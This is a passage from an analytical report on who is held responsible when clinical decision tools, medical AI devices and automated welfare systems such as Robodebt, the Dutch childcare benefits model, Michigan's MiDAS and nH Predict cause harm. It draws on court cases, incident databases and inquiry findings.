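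The trial court refused to admit Decter's opinions, partly because he was not an expert in software. Without them, the husband could not prove his case. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), appeal judges in the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision and sent the claims against both the doctor and the company to trial. They held that Decter did not need to understand the program's code because he was testifying about whether the drugs suited this patient.

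That reasoning could help patients harmed by AI whose workings nobody can explain. If a tool recommends a dangerous treatment, a doctor can testify that the treatment was dangerous. The reasoning would be less useful in the brain-scan case, because a radiologist could testify that the bleed was visible, but not that a tool with a known error rate should have caught that particular bleed.

Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, identified several questions that the appeal did not answer, including how accurate a program has to be and who is qualified to judge its accuracy. The company could argue that its recommendation did not cause the death, because Skounakis could not get the drugs without Sotillo's prescription. If the program told doctors to read the drugs' labels, the company might also rely on the learned intermediary rule, since it had pointed the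 doctor to the warnings.

Weiss notes that the thyroid hormone's label cautioned against using it for weight loss and carried a prominent warning against combining it with drugs such as phendimetrazine. Those warnings should have made Sotillo question the program's advice. The case is not a moral crumple zone, because she had substantial control and the company faced trial alongside her.

### Lawsuits over AI itself

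Lawsuits over injuries allegedly caused by AI in treatment have begun to appear but are at an early stage. In February 2026 Reuters reported on two patients in Texas who had strokes after sinus surgery. Their surgeons had used TruDi, a navigation system that shows where the instruments are inside the patient's head. The manufacturer, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had added machine learning to it in 2021. The patients allege that the system misled the surgeons about where their instruments were. One of the lawsuits also alleges that the company lowered its safety standards to get the new technology to market. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

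If the allegations are right, the surgeons had little practical control over the failure, because they used the system to locate instruments they could not see directly. But the AI may have had nothing to do with it if the company is right. The lawsuits show that patients injured during AI-assisted care will pursue a manufacturer. Better-known lawsuits over healthcare AI concern insurers that refused to pay for treatment, which are closer to benefits disputes.

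### Glucose records in Wales

A patient who sues has a financial reason to include every party that might pay. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant's conduct was criminal, which may make them more likely to focus on individuals. Two prosecutions of nurses, neither involving AI, show how different the outcomes can be.

Nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend measured patients' blood glucose with handheld meters and wrote the readings in paper notes. The meters also sent their results to a central database. Investigators found readings in the notes that had no match in the database and concluded that nurses had invented them. Prosecutors charged several nurses with wilful neglect.

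Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who gave expert evidence for the defence, describes the case in *Fix IT* (2021). The trial in Cardiff revealed that an engineer from Abbott, which made the meters, had deleted data from the system. A missing record therefore did not prove that a nurse had skipped a test. The judge excluded the data as unreliable, the prosecution collapsed, and the nurses on trial were acquitted. Two other nurses had already pleaded guilty and later went to prison, so we cannot assume that every missing record had an innocent explanation.

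Of all these cases, the prosecution of the acquitted nurses came closest to a moral crumple zone. The authorities blamed the nurses, who had no control over the database, and charged nobody at the manufacturer or the health board. The acquittals removed the criminal blame only after the nurses had spent a long time under suspicion. The case differs from Elish's examples in one respect, because the computer failure damaged the evidence about what the nurses had done rather than injuring a patient.

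Similar disputes could arise over AI tools, which often keep detailed logs. If the brain-scan tool's log wrongly showed that the radiologist never opened a flagged image, the radiologist might have only their memory to dispute it. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a defendant who challenges its records may need an expert and access to the system, both of which the defence had in the Bridgend case.

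### A drug cabinet in Tennessee

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed, which a doctor had ordered for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet but could not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override function, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

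In this setting, an override lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, so Vaught's use of one does not mean she rejected the software's advice. The hospital decided which drugs nurses could obtain this way, and Vaught said staff used overrides every day because a new records system was causing delays. According to Kaiser Health News, staff had used at least 20 overrides in three days for Murphey alone. The scanning area also had no barcode reader that Vaught could have used to check the drug.

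But Vaught missed several signs that she had the wrong drug. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium came as a powder that she had to mix. A warning on the vial's cap identified the drug as a paralysing agent. After giving the injection, she left without monitoring Murphey. Unlike the nurses acquitted in Wales, Vaught did not dispute what had happened, and she reported her mistake promptly. The trial was mainly about how serious her fault was.

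In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had already lost her job and her nursing licence. Vanderbilt had settled privately with the family and had not reported the error to regulators, although the law required it to. An investigator testified that state officials thought Vanderbilt bore heavy responsibility for the death, but prosecutors did not charge the hospital or anyone else there.

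Only Vaught, the nurse, was held criminally responsible. The hospital, which controlled the cabinet's settings, was not prosecuted. It is much harder to argue that Vaught had little control, because a reasonably careful nurse who read the vial would probably have prevented the death, even in a hospital where overrides were routine. As in the case of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash, poor safeguards made the error more likely but did not make it unavoidable.

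Convicting Vaught did not change how the cabinets worked. Typing two letters was enough to bring up the wrong drug. Manufacturers later offered software that requires five letters, which would separate "verse" from "vecur". This supports Calabresi's principle that the party best able to prevent the next accident should have a reason to do so, even if the person who made the error also deserves some blame.

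### How incident reports classify errors

Incident reports cover many events that never reach a court. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database, MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals have a narrower duty, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Each report describes the event and includes codes for details such as the harm to the patient and the problem with the device. After an investigation, the manufacturer can add codes for the probable cause.

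A device problem occurs when the product does not perform as it should. A use error is something the user did, or failed to do, that led to a different result from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the user was careless, and the FDA avoids the phrase "user error" in its guidance on device design because a confusing product can cause mistakes. By this definition, Booth made a use error when she signed the monitoring order, even though two appeal judges thought a jury could blame Cerner's design for it.

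The brain-scan case shows how much these categories can leave out.

| Event | Likely classification | What the code would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The tool stops working and sends no results | Device problem | Whether the hospital had a backup and told its radiologists to use it |
| A radiologist relies on the tool for a child's scan, although the developer tested it only on adults | Use error | Whether anyone had told the radiologist about this limit, or whether the software could have blocked the scan |
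| The radiologist dismisses a correct flag | Use error, if anyone reports it | How many false alarms the radiologist had already seen that day |
| The tool and the radiologist both miss a thin bleed | Unclear, and perhaps no report at all | Whether the radiologist had enough time, or whether the developer knew of the weakness |

*More than algorithms* (David Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports, dated from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. The researchers read each description and judged that 93 per cent of the events were problems with the device and 7 per cent were problems with how someone had used it. The most common contributor, in 82 per cent of events, was the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Relatively few reports involved the algorithm making a mistake with good data.

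About 16 per cent of the events involved actual harm to a patient. Use problems were roughly four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. Going by these figures, about half of the 19 or so use problems appear to have harmed someone, compared with about one in eight device problems.

This does not necessarily mean that people are more dangerous than the devices. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, because the same malfunction could cause harm next time. When a clinician misuses a tool and the patient is fine, there may be no report. The database would then be missing harmless use problems, which would make use problems look more harmful than they are. The estimate also depends on very few events.

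In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 of the events might be related to the AI. For another 148, about a third of the total, they had too little information to tell. Reports that do not show whether the AI contributed to an event are unlikely to help divide responsibility between the developer and the clinician.

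*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), by Boris Babic and colleagues, found 943 incident reports linked to 823 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. A lack of reports about a particular brain-scan tool is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. Hospitals may not have noticed its errors, or may have treated them as ordinary mistakes by radiologists.

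An increase in reports is also hard to interpret. Reuters found that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving the TruDi system after the manufacturer added AI, compared with eight in the roughly three years before. That is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, the later period was longer, and surgeons may have used the system more often. Nobody can calculate whether the risk to each patient rose without knowing the number of operations.

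Manufacturers submit most of the reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, often using information from a hospital that may face a lawsuit over the same event. The manufacturer has a reason to blame the user for an injury, and the hospital has a reason to blame the device. The FDA does not treat a report as an admission that the device, its manufacturer or the user caused the harm, and it warns that reports may be incomplete or inaccurate.

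Even an accurate incident report describes an event and its suspected cause, but would not normally record whether the hospital disciplined a radiologist, whether the patient sued or who paid. To learn whether clinicians take the blame for device problems, researchers would have to follow individual events from the incident report through the hospital's investigation to any complaint, settlement or disciplinary hearing, and many of those records are confidential. If the radiologist and the tool both miss a bleed, the hospital may record only a missed diagnosis, in which case the event would never enter the device database.

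## Who was held responsible when benefits systems failed

A doctor or nurse was always close to the error in the clinical cases, but in several of the best-known benefits-system failures, nobody at the agency looked at the file before the demand for money went out. Elish expects blame to fall on the person nearest to the failure, who in these benefits cases was often the claimant.

Blame came in two stages. While each system ran, the agency treated its output as evidence against the people it accused. After courts, auditors or journalists exposed the fault, attention moved to the officials and politicians behind it. Inquiries have documented the second stage much better than the first, although the first lasted for years and did most of the harm.

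| System | What the software did | Fixed rules or AI | Who decided each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Converted yearly income into supposed fortnightly income and calculated debts | Fixed rules | Often nobody, though some staff applied the averaging themselves |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, from 2013 | Scored applications for risk | A model that learned from earlier cases, alongside strict repayment rules | An employee, after the model had selected the case |
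| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Flagged claims, sent questionnaires and made findings of fraud | Fixed rules | Nobody |
| nH Predict, United States, subject of a 2023 lawsuit | Predicted how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital | AI, according to the lawsuit | Physicians and clinical staff, according to the insurer's plan documents |

Robodebt and MiDAS are therefore evidence about automation in general, not about AI.

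### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of Australian welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income claimants reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the two did not match and the claimant could not document the difference, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

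Suppose a shop worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in a fortnight. She earns A$20,800 over the year, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight out of work |
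|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | Not claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$350 |

She owes nothing, but the system would bill her A$4,550, which is 13 times A$350. More accurate data would not have helped, because her employer reported the right total and a yearly total does not show when she earned the money. Averaging works for people whose earnings hardly change during the year, but those people are less likely to need unemployment benefit for part of it.

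### Robodebt while it ran

Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for pay records when the figures did not match. Under the scheme, claimants had to get the records themselves, and some needed payslips from several years earlier. Claimants who could not produce them were given a debt, and private debt collectors pursued some of those who did not pay. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, told Michael West Media (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026) that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

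Ministers presented Robodebt as a campaign against cheats. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, warned on television that the government would track down people who defrauded the welfare system and that they might go to prison. When claimants complained to the press, Tudge's office gave journalists details of some of their cases. The royal commission into the scheme later called this use of their information an abuse of power. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

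Some claimants challenged their debts and won, but their wins did not help other claimants. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not appeal against these decisions, so no higher court had to rule on the method. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

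Senior officials knew early on that the scheme had a legal problem. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that the proposal would need new legislation. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to go ahead. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told two officials at Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that automatic averaging would be central to it.

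The same investigation found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 examination of the scheme. Her department left the 2014 legal advice out of its first response. In its second, it implied that the advice concerned a different proposal and that a later change had removed the need for legislation. The Ombudsman did not call averaging unlawful in the report that April, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years. Claimants had to prove that their debts were wrong, while officials who could have stopped Robodebt hid its legal weakness.

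Some frontline staff saw the mistake and objected, but they lacked the authority to stop it. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who worked on the scheme, alleges that she told her superiors it was wrong to average the incomes of casual workers whose pay varied. She says her team leader gave her three options in mid-2016: carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or "find a job outside the public service" (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Another compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, sent detailed objections to the head of the department in early 2017.

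### Robodebt after it was exposed

In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The money came from public funds, so no official paid damages.

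The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It also referred certain people to other bodies in a sealed section of its report, so for a time the public did not know their names.

The Australian Public Service Commission set up a taskforce to investigate possible breaches of the public service's code of conduct, according to its *Part A*. ACOSS, the national association of welfare charities, reports that the investigation covered 16 people and found 97 breaches by 12 of them. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The commissioner could not punish them because both had left the public service, but they must disclose the findings if they apply to rejoin.

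The broadcaster SBS reported that four people who still worked in the public service received sanctions, including fines, demotions and reprimands. The investigators thought no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. The most senior people named faced embarrassment, while less senior people who had stayed in their jobs lost pay or rank. This difference arose because the senior people had resigned or retired, rather than because of how much control each person had.

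The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal government, examined six other referrals. They concerned five officials and Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It had taken evidence from more than 40 witnesses, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

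The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, although it would have done so with enough admissible evidence. Both had made important admissions during its investigation, but the law prevents prosecutors from using those admissions against them. The commission thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without that evidence. Because the inquiry could compel people to answer, this rule helped the public learn what the officials had done, but it also made them harder to convict.

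The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Morrison. The royal commission had found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about whether the scheme needed legislation, a finding he rejected. The anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. These conclusions are compatible, because a minister can be careless without being corrupt, but the harshest formal finding was against officials.

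However, Withnell and Wilson had control over what they were blamed for, so neither was a moral crumple zone. Withnell described the scheme falsely to the department that might have blocked it, and Wilson kept important advice from the watchdog. The commission accepted, though, that the circumstances might make Withnell less morally culpable, and it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee that approved the spending.

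Robodebt was largely the government's own system, so there was no supplier comparable to the developer of a scan-reading tool. The department hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with operational problems. PwC drafted a critical report, which the department never received in final form, and later repaid its fee.

Blake gave evidence to the royal commission in January 2023. In a Federal Court lawsuit against the Commonwealth, reported in July 2026, she alleges that a director warned her before she testified that she could lose her job if she wasn't telling the truth, and that managers scrutinised her work more heavily afterwards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If she is right, she was penalised for drawing attention to the scheme, not for the false debts. This burden differs from the one Elish describes, though it could also discourage other officers from speaking up.

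### Parents treated as fraudsters in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax service pays parents an advance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. After a 2013 scandal in which organised groups had claimed Dutch benefits for people brought from Bulgaria, politicians and the press demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The tax service began investigating whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and stopped their payments during the investigations.

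It also used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the model as a self-learning algorithm that gave each application a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An employee reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why the model had picked them. The employee could easily have taken the selection itself as a sign that something was wrong.

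Much of the harm came not from the model but from a rule, which the courts upheld until 2019, that a parent who could not account for part of the cost lost the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 in a year and the benefit covered €10,000. If the parents could account for only €1,500 of their own €2,000 share, the tax service could demand the full €10,000 back. If it also decided that they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

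Missing paperwork for €500 could lead to a debt of €10,000 and an official label that implied dishonesty. Early reports, such as one in the magazine LINDA., described hundreds of parents wrongly treated as fraudsters, some of whom got into serious financial trouble. The number of recognised victims later rose to tens of thousands.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax service's treatment of 232 families who had used one childcare agency. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, advised the same year that the tax service had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers set her advice aside. As in Australia, the people who were warned had more control than the parents or the staff who handled their files.

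### A cabinet resigned and nobody stood trial

The political consequences were greater in the Netherlands than in Australia. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax service, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, the tax service, the parliament that had passed the strict law and the judges who had upheld it.

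Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation clearly accepted political responsibility, but it did Rutte little lasting harm. An election was already due in March, and his party won it. He stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister during part of the affair, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

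The criminal law produced no such result. In May 2020 two junior finance ministers reported their own tax service to the police. According to the tax publisher Nextens, they acted on advice from Hendrik Jan Biemond, a criminal lawyer, who thought the service might have committed two offences: discrimination in the course of official duties, and *knevelarij*, in which an official knowingly demands money that a citizen does not owe. Nextens also reported that the complaint covered the benefits directorate and two fraud teams from 2013 to 2017, but that Biemond's report did not single out any individual.

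The Openbaar Ministerie, the Dutch public prosecution service, told the ministers that courts had rarely convicted officials of either offence. On 7 January 2021 it announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. The finance ministry's top official was glad to have a decision and thought the matter had been on many employees' minds, according to a ministry newsletter, SCO-secretariaat's *Nieuwsbrief reactie SG Financiën op besluit OM* (2021). Ordinary staff were evidently worried about prosecution, even though the complaint named none of them.

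Victims asked the appeal court in The Hague to order a prosecution. The court refused in July 2022, and no further appeal was possible, according to *Uitspraak beklagprocedure* (2022), a government letter to parliament. The court accepted that there was a reasonable suspicion against the tax service, but the tax service is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution. That immunity extends to officials whose actions count as the state's own. According to Taxence, the court thought the tax service had violated basic principles of the rule of law but did not think this justified departing from settled case law.

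An exception would have applied to officials who acted for their own gain, but there was no sign that any had. The court considered that, given the political pressure to fight fraud, the officials believed, and were entitled to believe, that they were acting in the public interest. Some of the alleged offences were also too old to prosecute.

The employee's role in the process also helped to clear the agency of a discrimination charge, and nobody blamed the employee for the decision. Part of the official reasoning was that being selected by the model did not in itself delay anyone's payment, because an employee then had to decide on the facts of the case. That may be legally right, but it depends on the employee making a real individual judgement, and an employee who could not see why the model had selected a parent was in a poor position to make one.

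Lawyers for 87 victims also filed a complaint against Rutte, Snel, Asscher and three other present or former ministers, the justice minister told parliament (Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021). The official who reviewed the complaint found no basis for a criminal investigation, and no official or minister stood trial over the affair.

According to Nextens, parents eventually received at least €30,000 each, and the government cancelled their debts to public bodies so that these creditors would not take most of the money. The Dutch data-protection authority also fined the tax service €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. As with Robodebt, the institution used public money to pay both the compensation and the fine.

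This outcome resembles a responsibility gap, but it came from immunity rules rather than the machine. Those rules would also have applied if staff had selected every parent by hand. Ministers, managers and lawyers knew a good deal about what was happening and had the power to change it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The $52 million system reviewed six years of past claims using fixed rules, not AI. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's income over time, which the agency called income spreading. In an example from the dissenting opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a woman receives unemployment benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS divides the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter, assigns her earnings of $100 a week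 in January and flags her for possible fraud.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The result depended on a second question, about why the claimant had believed they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS automatically found that anyone who chose "I needed the money" had committed fraud. It did the same for anyone who did not reply within ten days, and federal investigators found that most of the fraud findings resulted from these missed deadlines. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits years earlier and had moved house or no longer checked their online accounts.

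The agency demanded the benefit back, added a penalty of four times that amount and charged interest at 1 per cent a month. In the dissent's example, $400 of benefit becomes a debt of $3,232 after four years. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS began to intercept tax refunds and wages. Patti Cahoo learned of her supposed debt of $34,475 when she checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy.

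People who tried to correct the error often could not. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on its letters unanswered. Claimants sometimes arrived at appeal hearings without knowing what they had to disprove. When some judges objected to the agency's private messages about cases, the agency took them off fraud appeals. Its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS in this way.

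The most quoted error rate comes from state auditors, who reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The dissenting judge noted in 2023 that this figure had since come into question. The state gave evidence that MiDAS had played a part in 67,740 fraud findings, and the claimants' lawyers argued that at least half were wrong. The agency attributed about 40,000 false accusations to errors in a computer system, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). If all of those were among the 67,740, the error rate was about 59 per cent.

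Frontline staff had almost no part in the accusations. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the system's conclusions. Employees in the collections unit spoke to claimants but could not judge whether a debt was valid. When callers asked about this, staff had to tell them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers. No court or official review treated these employees as the cause, though claimants may well have been angry with them.

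### Who answered for MiDAS

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had broken federal law. Two groups of claimants sued, one seeking money mainly from the state and the other from the officials and companies behind the system.

In the first case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state fought the claim for years. Attorney General Dana Nessel continued the defence, although she had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning for office. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million that October (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

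The settlement would have come to $500 each before legal fees if it had been divided among all 40,000 people. But it covered only those who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. Someone the agency had accused of fraud who had not yet paid anything would generally get nothing, because the settlement compensated people only for lost money.

The second case, *Cahoo*, tested whether individuals could be made to pay. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to give agency officials qualified immunity. The claimants alleged that the agency had stopped benefits and seized money without a meaningful hearing first, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* had clearly established the right to one. The court wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" in rejecting an attempt to blame the software.

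In 2023 the same court reached the opposite result for the two officials who remained in the case, Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had directed the agency, and Stephen Geskey, who had run its policy unit. By then a judge had refused to let the claimants sue as a class, which left four individuals. The evidence now showed that none of them had lost benefits she was receiving at the time. The agency had sent each of them notices with a right of appeal, and had taken money only months or years later. The majority knew of no earlier case from which the officials would have known this was unconstitutional.

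The judges disagreed mainly about when the agency had taken something from the claimants. The majority thought it happened when the state seized a tax refund or wages, so the claimants had time to appeal first. The dissenting judge thought it happened when the agency declared them guilty and imposed penalties. On that view, they had received only the misleading questionnaire beforehand, and a jury should decide whether the officials were responsible. The dissent fits the claimants' experience better, since an appeal does little for someone who learns of the accusation from a credit report. But earlier cases will often not have settled the law for a new kind of system.

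The majority agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and that software should not make findings about a person's intent. But it wrote that it would have decided the case the same way if staff had done everything by hand, so the officials were protected by a general rule for public servants, not by their use of software.

Moffett-Massey and Geskey did not have equal control. Moffett-Massey became director after most of the system was in place, but had the final say over forms and changes and defended automatic findings to federal regulators. Geskey testified that he had advised against using the decision trees to find fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, but he also drafted the letter defending the practice.

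In the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the trial judge at the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had already dismissed the claims against three less senior managers. None of them had approved the agency's unconstitutional policies. One, who led the collections unit, had no power to stop collections. The judge based the decision on what each manager had controlled, although the three had worked closest to the claimants' losses.

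The same ruling kept two contractors in the case. One of them, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency and managed the project. It helped write the specification, which required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention". It also recommended spreading income when better information was missing. CSG had advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud, but the agency did not. The judge thought a jury could conclude that the wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice.

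FAST Enterprises, which had built and configured most of MiDAS, argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions and that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue. The judge replied that FAST was trying to shift blame to a system it had implemented. FAST had also agreed in its contract that its letter templates would meet certain legal requirements. But the judge found FAST's arguments stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had little influence over the agency's policies.

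The claims against both companies were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023. The decision shows that a supplier cannot always escape such claims by pointing out that a government made the final choice, but not that either company was liable.

### Physicians' signatures and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. UnitedHealth, the largest provider, used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to predict how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the insurer used the prediction to cut off payment and overrode physicians' decisions, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

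One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the next year. Patients in this case were left with the cost of a disputed decision, but they were not accused of anything, unlike the people in the Australian, Dutch and Michigan cases.

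The dispute concerns both the patient's own doctor, who recommends care, and a physician working for the insurer, who can approve a denial. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that physicians and clinical staff made coverage decisions, and the company denies that nH Predict makes them. A spokesperson called nH Predict "a guide" to the care a patient may need and said coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

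The claimants think the insurer's physicians had little real freedom. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the report is accurate and the target applied to individual patients, a clinician could hardly have met it while using independent judgement.

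In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract by letting software replace the promised human decisions. The physician's signature is therefore central to the case. The insurer sees it as evidence that a qualified person decided, while the families may see it as evidence that the insurer used physicians to approve decisions the tool had already made. The families sued companies and have not sought damages from any individual physician.

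The complaint's best-known allegation is that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, which would mean about 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals for every 100,000 denials. Patients with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate may overstate how often the other denials were wrong. But the figures do suggest that the insurer could save money on wrong denials because so few patients challenged them.

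The case is still at an early stage, and by August 2026 no court had decided whether nH Predict or a physician really made the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether other patients can join the case as a class. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had paid too much for their insurance.

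### Why the claimant was blamed first

In the three public systems, the rules treated missing information as evidence against the claimant. An Australian without old payslips was given a debt based on averaged income, a Dutch parent who could not prove a small payment lost the whole benefit, and a Michigan claimant who did not respond was treated as having committed fraud. The agencies could have chosen a different default, such as closing the case or asking the employer, but their rules held claimants responsible for information the agencies lacked.

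Claimants also faced the accusation alone. A person who receives a wrong demand cannot know that thousands of others have received one too, and may suspect that they made a mistake. This helps explain why individual appeals did so little to stop Robodebt, and why blame moved away from claimants only when class actions, auditors and inquiries brought the cases together.

Many of these claimants met the three-part test for a moral crumple zone while the systems ran. The agency blamed them, they could not see or change the calculation, and the people who could change it faced no consequences for years. Applying the term to claimants extends Elish's idea, because claimants do not operate the system. The term also does not fit everyone the systems accused, since some people really had been overpaid and a few had cheated.

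After the failures were exposed, blame largely shifted to departments, senior officials and ministers, as one would expect from Elish's account of slow, large-scale failures. But they faced much more moral and political blame than legal liability. Governments paid compensation, a cabinet resigned and two Australian officials were publicly found corrupt. Yet none of the inquiries or lawsuits led to a criminal conviction, and the two Michigan supervisors won immunity from damages.

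The evidence on caseworkers is thin and consists mainly of one officer's unproven allegations in Australia, testimony about collections staff in Michigan and signs of anxiety among Dutch tax employees. The Australian conduct investigation publicly named only the two former department heads, so it is hard to tell how junior the others were. A caseworker could also have suffered abuse from claimants, a poor appraisal or pressure to resign without any of it reaching an inquiry.

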